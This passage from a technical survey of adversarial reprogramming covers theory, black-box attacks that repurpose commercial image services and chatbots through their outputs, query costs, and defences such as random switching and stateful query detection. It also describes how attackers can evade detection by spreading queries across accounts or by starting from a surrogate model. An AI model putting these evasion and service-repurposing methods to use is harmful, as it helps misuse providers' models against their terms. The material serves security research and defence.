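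Englert and Lazić call a neuron "helpful" if $a_j w_j^\top \varphi$ is positive. Such a neuron responds mostly to one class and pushes the output towards the right answer for it. An "unhelpful" neuron pushes towards the wrong answer. In a random network about half the neurons are of each kind, and they roughly cancel. The attacker wants a program p that leaves the helpful neurons alone and keeps the unhelpful ones quiet:

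$$w_j^\top p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is helpful} \\ -\sqrt{d/k^-} & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is unhelpful} \end{cases}$$

Here d is the number of input pixels and $k^-$ is the number of unhelpful neurons. With random weights, these k equations in d unknowns have a solution whenever k is no greater than d. The tiny network at the start of this section works the same way. Its first two neurons are helpful, and q = −2 silences the third, which is unhelpful.

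The theorem states that the expected accuracy of the reprogrammed network can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the input grows. The two main conditions are that the pictures are not bright enough to reactivate the silenced neurons, and that the network has enough neurons for the helpful ones to average out the noise. The theorem describes what random networks contain. It doesn't provide a practical attack, because the attacker has to know φ to build p, and anyone who knows φ can already solve the task by multiplying it with the picture and looking at the sign.

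A related theorem in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams and Ryoo, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. It shows that networks with fixed random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region even when training adjusts only their biases. An adversarial program also acts as a set of biases, but only in the first layer. The attacker can set these biases independently only if that layer has no more neurons than the image has pixel values. The theorem therefore makes the flexibility of random networks less surprising, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can use it.

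Englert and Lazić then returned to realistic networks and found a mundane problem, as Elsayed's team had suspected. All six of the designs they tested use batch normalisation, in which a layer subtracts a recorded mean from its inputs and divides by a recorded spread. The layer normally records these values during training. In an untrained network, the software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1, so the layers leave their inputs unchanged and signals can grow or shrink unchecked. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 images of pure noise through each random network, let the layers record the mean and spread of what they received, and then froze everything, so the networks had still learned nothing from real images.

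They also changed how they combined the digit with the program. Instead of putting the digit in the middle of a frame, they enlarged it to the full image and blended it in, with a weight of about 4.6% for the digit and 95.4% for the program. The six random networks then scored between 72.0% and 91.8% on MNIST, averaged over five sets of random weights. Four of the designs closely match ones from 2018:

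| Untrained network | Elsayed and colleagues | Englert and Lazić |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3 | 72.0 |

The highest score, 91.8%, came from a version of EfficientNet. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an untrained EfficientNet had scored 11.8%, the same as without a program. The comparisons are not quite fair, because blending also worked better than framing in most of Englert and Lazić's own tests. But they are enough to reject the claim that random networks generally resist reprogramming. Training still helps, since the trained networks from 2018 scored at least 95% on the same digits.

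### Training that takes the flexibility away

Training can also do the opposite. Englert and Lazić proved this for the same kind of one-hidden-layer network, trained on two classes that are very easy to separate. Any two pictures from the same class have a positive product when multiplied pixel by pixel and summed, and any two from different classes have a product of zero or less. If training continues indefinitely in tiny steps, every neuron either fades to nothing in relative terms or lines up with one of two directions, $v_+$ for the positive class and $v_-$ for the negative. However many neurons the network started with, its output becomes proportional to

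$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v_+^\top x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v_-^\top x)$$

This can be positive only if $(v_+ - v_-)^\top x$ is positive, and negative only if $(v_+ - v_-)^\top x$ is negative. The network therefore chooses labels almost as a linear model would, and the argument about linear models applies again. Suppose a picture x should be labeled positive and its negative −x should be labeled negative. For a program p to get both right, $(v_+ - v_-)^\top(p+x)$ must be positive and $(v_+ - v_-)^\top(p-x)$ must be negative. Subtracting the second from the first cancels p and shows that $(v_+ - v_-)^\top x$ must be positive. If the new task's pattern points the other way, no program can get both right, and accuracy on large inputs approaches 50%.

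An attacker could try swapping the two labels. The theorem covers either label map, but only if the attacker fixes the map before knowing the task. For any fixed map, every program fails when the patterns are on the wrong side. An attacker who chooses the map to suit the task avoids this obstacle. Englert and Lazić did not test whether long training protects real networks, so owners should not rely on it. Still, the proof gives a concrete example of what Zheng and colleagues suspected in the Chinese-digit networks, where an easy original task may have left a function too simple to reprogram.

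### Does a better victim make a better tool?

People who reuse models legitimately have asked which model they should pick. *Model Reprogramming* (2022), a survey of the method, offers one answer. Under assumptions that include a one-to-one label map, the error on the new task is at most the model's error on its original task plus a Wasserstein distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. Here the two collections are the network's internal responses to its original inputs and its internal responses to the new inputs after the program has transformed them.

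The bound suggests choosing an accurate model and a program that makes the network's internal representations of the new inputs resemble those of the old ones. This is compatible with the finding that similar tasks have no advantage, because the bound uses the distance after the program has changed the inputs. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a large distance does not show that reprogramming will fail.

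Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, tried to explain why better victims often give better results. They treat the reprogrammed model as a very wide network, for which there is a well-developed theory. For each pair of pictures, they multiply together the gradients of the network's output with respect to everything the attacker can adjust. The products form a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue, the average squared error on N training examples is at most

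$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sigma+\lambda_{\min}}\,\|Y\|^2$$

where Y holds the correct answers and σ is a small positive constant that stabilises the calculation. A large $\lambda_{\min}$ means that the attacker can adjust the output for each picture fairly independently of the others. In a linear model with a fixed label map, every picture has the same output gradient, so $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and the bound promises nothing.

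This is consistent with the work of Zheng and colleagues, who wanted gradients to agree. They measured gradients of the loss, while Chung and colleagues use gradients of the output. If two pictures need opposite answers, their loss gradients agree when their output gradients are opposed. One change to the program then raises the output for one picture and lowers it for the other.

Chung and colleagues show that a large smallest eigenvalue in the victim's kernel lowers the upper limit on the victim's error and, under further assumptions, on the reprogrammed model's error. At least one of these assumptions cannot be checked in practice, and their plain convolutional networks did not follow the prediction. The experiments are also weak evidence about adversarial programs because the attacks performed poorly. When the team put a trainable frame around CIFAR-10 photos, accuracy was between 7%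 and 16%, about the same as guessing. With a trainable layer in front of the network, accuracy was between 38% and 48%.

### Reachable labels and relabelling

All these accounts depend on the inner workings of the victim model. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) instead analyses the two parts that the attacker controls, the program and the label map, when the victim returns only a label. It examines how many examples the attacker needs to find a pair that is nearly the best available, and how much error remains even then.

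For m pictures from the new task, each program makes the victim return a list of m labels. A list is reachable if at least one program can produce it. The label map then translates a reachable list into answers. If R(m) is the largest possible number of reachable lists for m pictures, and H(m) is the largest number of different translations that the allowed label maps can give any one of them, then the attacker can produce at most R(m) × H(m) different lists of answers.

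The count matters because an attacker who could produce every possible list could fit any set of examples, including wrongly labelled ones, and a good fit would prove nothing about new pictures. Ye and colleagues show that, if the attacker picks the program and label map that do best on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on new pictures exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

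$$4\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log R(2n)+\log H(2n)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The formula uses 2n because the proof compares the examples with an imaginary second set of the same size. The logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the program and the label map each add a separate term.

For a program that the attacker adds to the picture, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best error is, apart from logarithmic factors, about

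$$\frac{c\,p + d_H + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where p is the number of adjustable values in the program, $d_H$ measures the variety of the allowed label maps, and c depends on the victim. For a linear victim c is a constant, and for a plain ReLU network it grows in proportion to the number of layers. Halving ε requires four times as many examples. Ye and colleagues also construct a family of two-answer tasks on which no learning method can avoid this additive cost, so it is not just an artefact of their proof.

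The formula is a very pessimistic forecast of how much data a real attack needs. The MNIST frame of 2018 had 265,851 adjustable values. Even if we ignore c and all other constants, the formula would require over 100 million examples to come within 5 percentage points. The attackers had 60,000, and their programs still worked on new digits. The bound has to hold for the worst possible task, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting.

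More data also cannot remove all the error. Ye and colleagues divide the remaining error, excluding what is unavoidable in the task itself, into two parts. The first comes from lost information. If the victim gives framed threes and framed eights the same label, no label map can separate them. The AlexNet that labeled almost every framed digit a "jigsaw puzzle" is an extreme case. The second part comes from restrictions on the label map. The victim may label some sevens "hen" and others "ostrich", which is harmless if both can mean seven but lowers accuracy if the attacker allows only one label per answer. Reducing the first part requires a better program, while the second can be reduced by loosening the restrictions on the label map.

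This split also explains why an attacker can need few examples and still fail. A linear victim network has relatively few reachable lists, so finding the best program for it takes less data, but that program may still perform poorly.

Ye and colleagues demonstrated both parts with two small networks that had learned upright MNIST digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. The attacker could leave the image unchanged or choose among four rotations. The label map could split the digits at a single threshold, such as "five and above means odd", or assign each digit freely. With rotation and free assignment, the error was below 1% after 50 examples. With free assignment but no rotation, it was 35% to 40% even after 3,200 examples. With rotation but only a threshold, it was 34% to 36%, because odd and even digits alternate and no threshold can separate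 them.

The same test on untrained networks gave errors of 44% and 51%, close to guessing. Ye and colleagues conclude that the attacker's freedom helps only if the victim network already separates what matters for the new task. That holds for an attacker with four rotations to choose from, but not in general. Englert and Lazić's attacker could adjust at least 150,528 pixel values, which was enough freedom to find programs that made random networks separate the digits.

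## Reprogramming a model through its public interface

So far, the attacker has computed gradients from the victim model's weights. A customer of the photo-labelling service has only black-box access and sees just the labels and probabilities the service returns. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, showed that the probabilities can be enough to find an adversarial program. They presented the method as a way to reuse models when data is scarce, but it works equally well without the owner's permission.

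### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The attacker uploads a framed picture and works out the loss from the returned probabilities. They then change the frame slightly in a random direction, upload the picture again, and see whether the loss rose or fell. If W holds the d adjustable numbers behind the frame, f(W) is the loss, and $U_j$ is a random direction of length 1, this comparison gives the estimate

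$$g_j = b\,\frac{f(W+\beta U_j)-f(W)}{\beta}\,U_j$$

Here β is the length of the change, which Tsai and colleagues set to 0.01. The fraction is the approximate slope of the loss in the direction $U_j$. For example, if the loss falls from 2.300 to 2.297, the slope is −0.3. On average, a random direction multiplied by its slope gives the true gradient divided by d, so the team set the scaling factor b to d.

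One random direction says very little about the gradient, so the attacker averages q of them:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} g_j$$

This estimator is one-sided because it compares every changed frame with the same starting frame, so each picture takes q + 1 queries. The rest of the search works as before, with $\bar g$ in place of the true gradient.

The estimate is extremely noisy. For an image with 268,203 colour values and q = 25, the estimated gradient typically makes an angle of more than 89 degrees with the true one. The search can still progress because the errors point in new random directions at each step and mostly cancel, while the small correct part adds up. A larger q gives a better estimate but requires more queries. The method depends on the service returning probabilities. If it returned only the top label, such a small change would almost never alter it, so the estimated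 slope would almost always be zero.

Tsai and colleagues also let several of the victim's labels stand for one answer. If $S_j$ is the set of labels assigned to answer j, and $F_s(X)$ is the probability of label s for the framed picture X, the score for answer j is

$$h_j(F(X)) = \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{s\in S_j}F_s(X)$$

For example, "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" might all mean that a brain scan shows autism. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score for autism is their average, 0.2. The team assigned each class the labels that the model most often gave its images before the search, which raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points over a random assignment.

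### Medical images

Tsai and colleagues tested the method on three medical tasks, using networks trained on ImageNet. They had access to the networks' weights, but the black-box search used only the outputs.

The first task was to recognise autism from brain scans, which the team converted into 200-by-200-pixel maps of how activity in different regions is correlated. When reprogrammed using only its outputs, the network ResNet 50 scored 70.3%, compared with 73.0% for a white-box program. It scored 79.3% against 80.5% at sorting photos of retinas into five grades of diabetic retinopathy, and 81.7% against 82.1% at classifying seven types of skin lesion.

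The skin result is less impressive than it looks, because about 70% of the images belong to one class. The team balanced the training images but does not mention balancing the test images. If the test images kept the original proportions, always guessing the most common class would score about 70%, so reprogramming would have added about 12 percentage points. The brain scans are split almost evenly, with 503 from people with autism and 531 from people without, so 70% accuracy there is a real but modest success.

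An extra test on faces gives the clearest evidence that the black-box search works. ResNet 50 identified 50 people with 98.3% accuracy, while guessing would score 2%. But the task was easy, since a network trained from scratch on the same 750 photos reached 95.9%.

### What it cost on commercial services

Tsai and colleagues then paid to reprogram models on two commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft's Custom Vision. On Clarifai, they used two content filters, one that judges whether an image is "not safe for work" (NSFW) and another that sorts images into five moderation categories. Custom Vision trains models on data that customers upload, so the team had it train a traffic sign classifier and then reprogrammed that classifier.

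| Victim model | New task | q | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai NSFW | Autism | 15 | 12,800 | 64.0 | $14.24 |
| Clarifai NSFW | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.7 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai moderation | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.1 | $13.52 |
| Clarifai moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.3 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai moderation | Retinopathy | 15 | 15,200 | 71.0 | $18.24 |
| Clarifai moderation | Retinopathy | 25 | 26,400 | 72.8 | $31.68 |
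| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.2 | $3.72 |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.3 | $11.16 |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.8 | $20.46 |

The team's figure of under $24 for the autism task covers only one of the two services. Each query cost between a tenth and a fifth of a cent. The experiment shows that someone can use a service for an unintended task, but not that they can get its computing power for free, since the team paid for every query.

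The autism tests used only 104 scans, so a difference of two percentage points is about two scans. The best scores are still well above the 51% expected from always giving the more common answer. The retinopathy scores are less convincing because most patients in screening programmes have no retinopathy, so a program that always answered "none" might score as well.

The query totals are also surprisingly low. Each Microsoft total is exactly 930 × (q + 1), enough for one pass through the 930 training scans. With the team's usual batches of 20 scans, this allows about 47 updates to the program, each based on a very noisy gradient.

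### Later attempts need more queries

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, found black-box reprogramming much harder on a wider range of tasks. They tested a network trained on ImageNet on ten image collections, including flowers, cars and traffic signs. White-box programs averaged 56.8% accuracy, while the method of Tsai and colleagues averaged 20.4%, despite using 1.7 billion queries in total. The gap on the medical tasks had been at most 3 percentage points, perhaps because those tasks had only a few classes of uneven size, which left little room for a larger gap. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they ran the older methods with the published code and recommended settings.

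They did have some success with Clarifai. After a search using 160 satellite photos, the reprogrammed service sorted 8,100 others into ten classes with 68.1% accuracy. The search cost $38.40 and the test $9.70. A newer method, BlackVIP, which computes a different pattern for each picture, reached 72.1% for $67.30. The Clarifai test is better evidence than the 104 brain scans, but it does not separate the effect of the program from that of the label map, since some of Clarifai's original labels may already have matched the satellite photos.

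On OpenAI's GPT-4o, the search did not improve accuracy. The model scored 59.4% when asked directly to classify the satellite photos and 59.1% with the program from Tsai and colleagues' method. In one example with a photo of a flower, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the added pattern and still identified the flower. On LLaVA, an open model that also handles images and text, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 34.1%, although a white-box program reached 91.3%. The black-box search therefore missed a good program that existed for LLaVA. One likely reason is that the team had both models write out a confidence score for each class. A tiny change to an image may leave a written score unchanged, in which case the search gets no information about whether the change helped.

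Attackers can also search for a program without estimating gradients. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, did this with a genetic algorithm. Each program divides the image into rectangles and changes the brightness, colour, compression or shape of each one. The algorithm keeps the programs that best separate two classes, combines and mutates them, and repeats. Cerreta and Costa call the result a backdoor, but it is adversarial reprogramming because they did not alter the model.

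Cerreta and Costa mainly attacked a widely available NSFW filter from the company Falconsai, reprogramming it to classify faces as Black or white. Three runs gave accuracies of 73%, 84% and 86% on an evenly split test set. Programs that classified faces by sex, or by age as above or below 25, were only 64% to 66% accurate. The racial classifier is close to a harm Elsayed and colleagues had warned about, in which people use a service for a task its provider forbids. But Cerreta and Costa ran the filter on their own computer, and each search took about 10 million queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, one search would cost about $10,000 on a commercial service.

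### Randomising the network

The first defence tested against reprogramming makes the victim model unpredictable. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides a network into blocks and gives each block several versions with different weights. For every input, the network picks one version of each block at random. Two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible paths, all trained to do the original task. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by less than half a percentage point.

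Wang and colleagues tested the defence against a white-box attacker who reprogrammed a CIFAR-10 network to classify MNIST digits. Without protection, the reprogrammed network scored up to 95.1%. Random switching reduced this substantially and did better than the other randomised defences they tried. It might hinder a black-box attacker even more, though they did not test this. The two losses in each comparison would usually come from different paths, and dividing by a small β magnifies the resulting difference.

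### Looking for repeated queries

A service can also try to detect an attacker's search for an adversarial program. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* adapted a detector that other researchers had built against evasion attacks. The detector stores each user's queries and uses a small network to turn every image into a list of 256 numbers. The network is trained on pairs of ImageNet photos to place photos with the same label close together and photos with different labels far apart. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest stored queries and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the service can block the account. An attacker who estimates gradients sends many almost identical images, so their queries lie unusually close together.

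The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photos sent in random order. At that rate, if a single flag blocks an account, a customer who uploads several thousand photos can expect to be blocked. Real customers' images may also be more repetitive than a random sample of ImageNet.

After each detection, the team emptied the detector's memory, on the assumption that the attacker would open a new account. The detector can therefore flag at most one query in 51. With D detections in Q queries, the share of possible detections is

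$$\sigma^* = \frac{51D}{Q}$$

In attacks on AlexNet and ResNet 50, the detector raised between 83% and 97% of the maximum number of flags. In one retinopathy attack on AlexNet, it raised 2,266 flags in 134,400 queries, or 86% of the maximum.

An attacker can be detected less often by first making a program on a different network whose weights they have, then adjusting it with a few queries to the real victim. The detector then made 68% to 89% of the possible detections. These percentages understate the attacker's gain because the number of queries also fell. In a skin-lesion attack on ResNet 50, starting from an AlexNet program cut flags from 779 to 73 with only a small loss of accuracy, so the attacker would need about a tenth as many accounts.

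The reported query totals seem to cover only part of a search. Each equals the number of test images times q + 1 (for example, 2,400 × 56 = 134,400). But the team describes a search with ten passes through 3,000 training images, which would take 1.68 million queries. If the detection rate stayed the same, the attacker would lose about 28,000 accounts instead of 2,266. For skin lesions, a full search with q = 65 would take over 5 million queries instead of 51,480. The defence may therefore deter attackers much more than the published counts suggest.

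The attacker's gain is also smaller than it looks. The reprogrammed networks scored between 77% and 80% without the head start from another network, but always giving the most common answer for skin lesions might again score about 70%.

The team acknowledges that it did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it, and that it gave the detector unlimited memory. Research on evasion attacks suggests that the first limitation matters a great deal. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes attackers who spread queries over several accounts or add random changes that make the queries look less alike. A service can respond by comparing queries across all accounts and accepting looser matches, but it then flags more harmless images, such as successive frames from a security camera.

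To reduce these false alarms, Lee and colleagues added a second check. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the returned probabilities are related over time. Lee and colleagues expect ordinary camera frames not to produce this kind of relationship. In some tests, their detector found every attack, with false alarms on at most 6% of query sequences. Reprogramming also uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so the same approach may detect it, but the tests covered only evasion.

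### When is the computation worth stealing?

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, observe that reprogramming is pointless if the attacker can train an equally accurate model that costs less to run than the step that prepares inputs for the victim. Few models could meet that standard, because adding a frame to a picture costs almost nothing. But an attacker also has to find the program and get access to the service. Suppose the search costs S and each later query costs p, while training a model of one's own costs T and running it costs c per picture. For n pictures, reprogramming is cheaper if

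$$S + np < T + nc$$

This will rarely hold for a paying customer. Providers normally charge more for a query than the computing costs them, so p is usually larger than c, and a black-box search usually costs more than training a small model.

Zhang and colleagues spent $48.10 to search for a program on Clarifai and classify 8,100 satellite photos with 68.1% accuracy. They also adapted a free network on their own computer, using the same number of labelled photos and no outside service, and reached 80.1% accuracy. A local network of this kind took 60 milliseconds per photo on one consumer graphics card, or about eight minutes for all 8,100.

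Stolen accounts or free trials could reduce p to zero. The thief would still save only the computing time their own model would need, which is about 17 hours on the same card for a million photos. Theft is therefore worthwhile only at very large volumes, which a provider is most likely to notice.

The case for reprogramming is stronger when labelled examples are scarce. With four satellite photos per class, BlackVIP scored 69.3% on a victim model called CLIP, compared with 59.7% for the local network. With eight, the scores were 71.7% and 68.1%, but with sixteen the local network was ahead by almost 7 percentage points. Tsai and colleagues' results on brain scans seem to support this, since ordinary fine-tuning of ResNet 50 reached only 52.9%. However, they trained the comparison networks with very small steps for only 50 passes, which may have been too little. A published method designed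 for these scans had already reached 69.4%, almost as much as the reprogrammed network.

An attacker might instead want specialist knowledge that they cannot easily reproduce. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a model trained on skin diseases. It scored 62.5% on skin lesions when used normally and 63.2% when reprogrammed with BlackVIP, so reprogramming added almost nothing over ordinary use.

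Copying the service's answers can also work better than reprogramming the service. In Zhang and colleagues' own method, the user sends each of the 160 training photos to the service once, trains a local network to imitate the answers, and then reprograms that network using exact gradients. With Clarifai, this reached 83.2% accuracy and cost 20 cents. Most of that accuracy probably came from the local network, which reached 80.1% without Clarifai.

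These costs may help explain why reports of real attacks are hard to find. Shepherd treats theft of computing power as a future problem and names no cases. The later studies by Cerreta and Costa and by Zhang and colleagues also describe no reprogramming of a live service outside research. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a provider might not notice an attack or might keep it quiet. But S can be close to zero for a chatbot that follows instructions, because the user can describe the new task.

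## Reprogramming text models and models that follow instructions

An attacker can learn a frame for a photo classifier because each colour value can move a little in either direction. Text cannot be adjusted this way, because a text classifier receives a list of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters), each represented by its number in a fixed vocabulary. Adding 0.3 to token 512 does not give a valid token, and adding 1 gives token 513, which may be unrelated to token 512. The new task may also use a different vocabulary, such as letters where the victim model expects words.

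### Translating one vocabulary into another

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, replaced the frame with a rule that rewrites each new input in the victim model's vocabulary. Their rule chooses each output word based on five neighbouring input tokens. The simplest alternative, giving every token one fixed substitute, worked much less well in their tests. A full machine-translation model would be flexible enough, but it would need about as much computation as a new classifier.

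The program is a table θ. For each of the k = 5 positions in the window and each token $t$ of the new task, it holds a score for every word the victim knows. The attacker adds up the five lists of scores and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\theta\big[j,\;t_{i+\lfloor k/2\rfloor-j}\big], \qquad \pi_i=\mathrm{softmax}(h_i)$$

The attacker then draws output word $s_i$ from the probabilities $\pi_i$. In one experiment, the victim model classified questions by what they asked about, and the new task was to tell which of five languages a surname came from. The program turned "Murphy" into "world live exp city What University all is off". The victim model classified this as a question about a location, a label that the attacker had mapped to "Scottish".

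Choosing a word is a jump, so the victim's gradient cannot pass back through the choice to θ. With white-box access, the team solved this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick. During training, the victim receives a weighted blend of all its words instead of a single word, and word n gets the weight

$$g_i^n=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i^n+r_n)/T\big)}{\sum_m\exp\big((\log\pi_i^m+r_m)/T\big)}$$

Here $r_n$ is random noise and T is a "temperature". At a high temperature, the weight is spread over many words. The attacker gradually lowers T during training until nearly all the weight is on a single word, so the blend behaves almost like real text.

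The black-box attacker sees only labels, and uses a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE. The program draws a sequence of words, the attacker submits it, and the reward r is +1 if the returned label stands for the correct answer and −1 if it does not. The attacker then moves θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_i(s_i)\Big]$$

which they estimate by averaging over many sequences. This makes words from successful sequences more likely and words from failed ones less likely. Because REINFORCE changes whole words, it does not need the probabilities that the gradient estimate for image services relied on.

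The table gives test accuracy in percent, as a range over three network designs. The tweets task is to classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative.

| Original task | New task | White-box | Black-box | White-box, untrained victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Surnames | 97.0–99.7 | 81.0–93.5 | 44.3–93.1 |
| Questions | Tweets | 83.5–87.5 | 73.5–82.3 | 50.0–76.3 |
| Surnames | Questions | 95.2–97.6 | 68.6–95.0 | 28.2–80.0 |
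| Surnames | Tweets | 84.3–86.5 | 78.8–83.0 | 51.5–69.3 |
| Film reviews | Tweets | 86.8–88.3 | 80.8–84.0 | 50.5–84.3 |

White-box reprogramming was nearly as accurate as networks trained from scratch for the new tasks, which scored almost 100% on surnames, 97% to 98% on questions and 87% to 89% on tweets. It is less clear how much of the classification the victim network did. The image frame was the same for every picture, but this program's output depends on the input, so it can do some of the classification itself. For surnames, the program has 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 adjustable numbers. It could learn to output "Who" for typically Portuguese letter combinations, and the victim would then do little more than count the program's output words.

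To check whether the victim model contributes to the result, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer network with the same five-token window and no victim model. It scored 71.5% on surnames, 83.8% on questions and 74.8% on tweets. White-box reprogramming scored higher in every case, so the victim does contribute. But one victim architecture reached 93.1% on surnames with random weights, so the victim's training sometimes accounted for only a small part of its contribution.

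### Text and DNA as pictures

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara and colleagues made ImageNet classifiers label text and DNA. Their program stores a small square of coloured pixels for each token and lays the squares out in reading order to form an image 384 pixels wide. One image holds 576 tokens if each square is 16 by 16 pixels. The attacker learns the squares by gradient descent, with white-box access. Each class in the new task is assigned ten ImageNet labels and takes the highest score among them, so after training the attacker needs only the victim model's top label.

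This layout suits a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Convolutional networks could also process the pictures.

The DNA tasks give the best evidence that the victim contributes to the result. One task was to find splice junctions, where coding and non-coding stretches of a gene meet, in sequences 60 letters long. DNA has only four letters, so the program has very few squares to learn and cannot recognise a junction by itself. The victim has to use the order of the letters. A vision transformer trained on photos scored 95.3%, while the best network the team trained from scratch on DNA scored 93.3%. The difference is only about ten of the 490 test sequences, but it is surprising that the transformer even matched a network built for the task. On a second task, telling whether a stretch of DNA wraps around a certain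 protein, the same transformer scored 82.6% and the purpose-built network 86.8%.

Models usually scored much higher on splice junctions with weights trained on photos than with random weights. ResNet-50 scored 94.5% with trained weights and 48.6% with random ones, although Inception V3's score fell only from 95.1% to 91.2%.

The text results are less informative about the victim models. On film reviews, the highest score came from a vision transformer with random weights. A simple word-frequency method classifies 88.5% of these reviews correctly, so a program with a separate square for every word could probably do most of the classification itself.

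The team also hid the squares in an ordinary photo, changing no pixel value by more than 10% of its range, and the transformer still scored 95.1% on splice junctions. In another test, the attacker saw the probabilities of only three ImageNet labels and learned a formula to convert them into scores for 14 encyclopedia topics. Accuracy was 96.3%, so offering only a few labels does not protect a service, at least if it returns probabilities.

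### From programs to prompts

Language models offer a more direct way around the problem of discrete words. They first look up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Embeddings are continuous, so anyone who can insert their own can go back to ordinary gradient descent.

Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, did this with RoBERTa, a model that had learned to fill in blanks in text. They placed up to 20 learned vectors around the input, along with a blank. Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. If T(x) is the review with the vectors and the blank added, and f is the network's response at the blank, the probability of answer y is

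$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(v_y\cdot f(T(x))\big)}{\sum_c\exp\big(v_c\cdot f(T(x))\big)}$$

where each answer c has its own learned vector $v_c$. The label map is therefore learned together with the program. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, this scored 81.6 with fewer than 25,000 adjustable numbers per task. Retraining all 355 million of RoBERTa's weights scored 88.1. Hambardzumyan and colleagues presented the method as adversarial reprogramming, although it had no adversary. They also found it easier to see why it should work on text than on photos, because in a language model the program and the data are both language.

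Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) simplified the idea further in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They put learned vectors in front of the text and let the model, T5, write its answer as normal. In the version of T5 with 11 billion weights, 100 such vectors worked as well as retraining the whole model. Even one vector gave strong results at that size, while smaller versions generally needed more.

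Some behaviors were hard to override this way. T5 was originally trained to begin every answer with a special marker. Some mid-sized versions failed to give a valid label on many tasks, and scored zero on them, until Lester and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary text.

A chatbot's public interface normally accepts text and files, not embeddings, so these learned vectors are mainly useful to people who run the model themselves.

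### One definition for three methods

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, argue that model reprogramming, prompt tuning and plain instructions are versions of one method. In each case, someone leaves the network f unchanged and builds a new function around it:

$$f'(x)=O\big(f(I(x,c))\big)$$

The function I changes the input, perhaps using a context c such as a task description or worked examples, and the function O converts the model's output into an answer. This is the 2018 method with a wider choice of both functions.

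| Method | Where the input changes | Is the change learned? | How the output is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reprogramming | Raw input or embeddings | Yes | Through a label map, fixed or learned |
| Prompt tuning | Embeddings or deeper layers | Yes | Directly, by a rule, or through a learned layer |
| Plain instructions | Raw input | No, a person writes it | Directly or by a rule |

Under this definition, typing "Is this review positive or negative?" serves the same function as the frame that made a photo classifier recognize digits. This seems to describe the mechanics correctly, and it explains why the attack became an ordinary engineering tool. But the definition leaves out permission, and reprogramming was an attack because it was done without permission. The definition also requires the new task to be outside the network's original training, which is clear for a photo classifier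 made to count squares but vague for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

### Reprogramming with permission

Reprogramming leaves the model's weights fixed, so there is little to train and a few examples can be enough. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reprogrammed a language model with 32 training examples, and it outperformed GPT-3, a far larger model using written prompts, on two language tasks. Ye and colleagues list models reprogrammed for less similar data, including sound models that classify other time series and language models that fill gaps in protein sequences.

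Reprogramming can also test what a model was trained on. In *Repromia*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) used it for membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model tends to be more confident about text it was trained on, but the difference is often slight. Their tool, ReproMIA, learns vectors to put in front of a text to increase this difference.

For each token, ReproMIA takes the model's log-probability, subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary, and divides the result by the spread. It then averages the lowest scores, because it is a good sign of memorisation when the model gives a fairly high probability to a word that would normally be surprising. The tester trains the vectors on texts they already know to be in or out of the model's training data, concentrating on the pairs hardest to tell apart.

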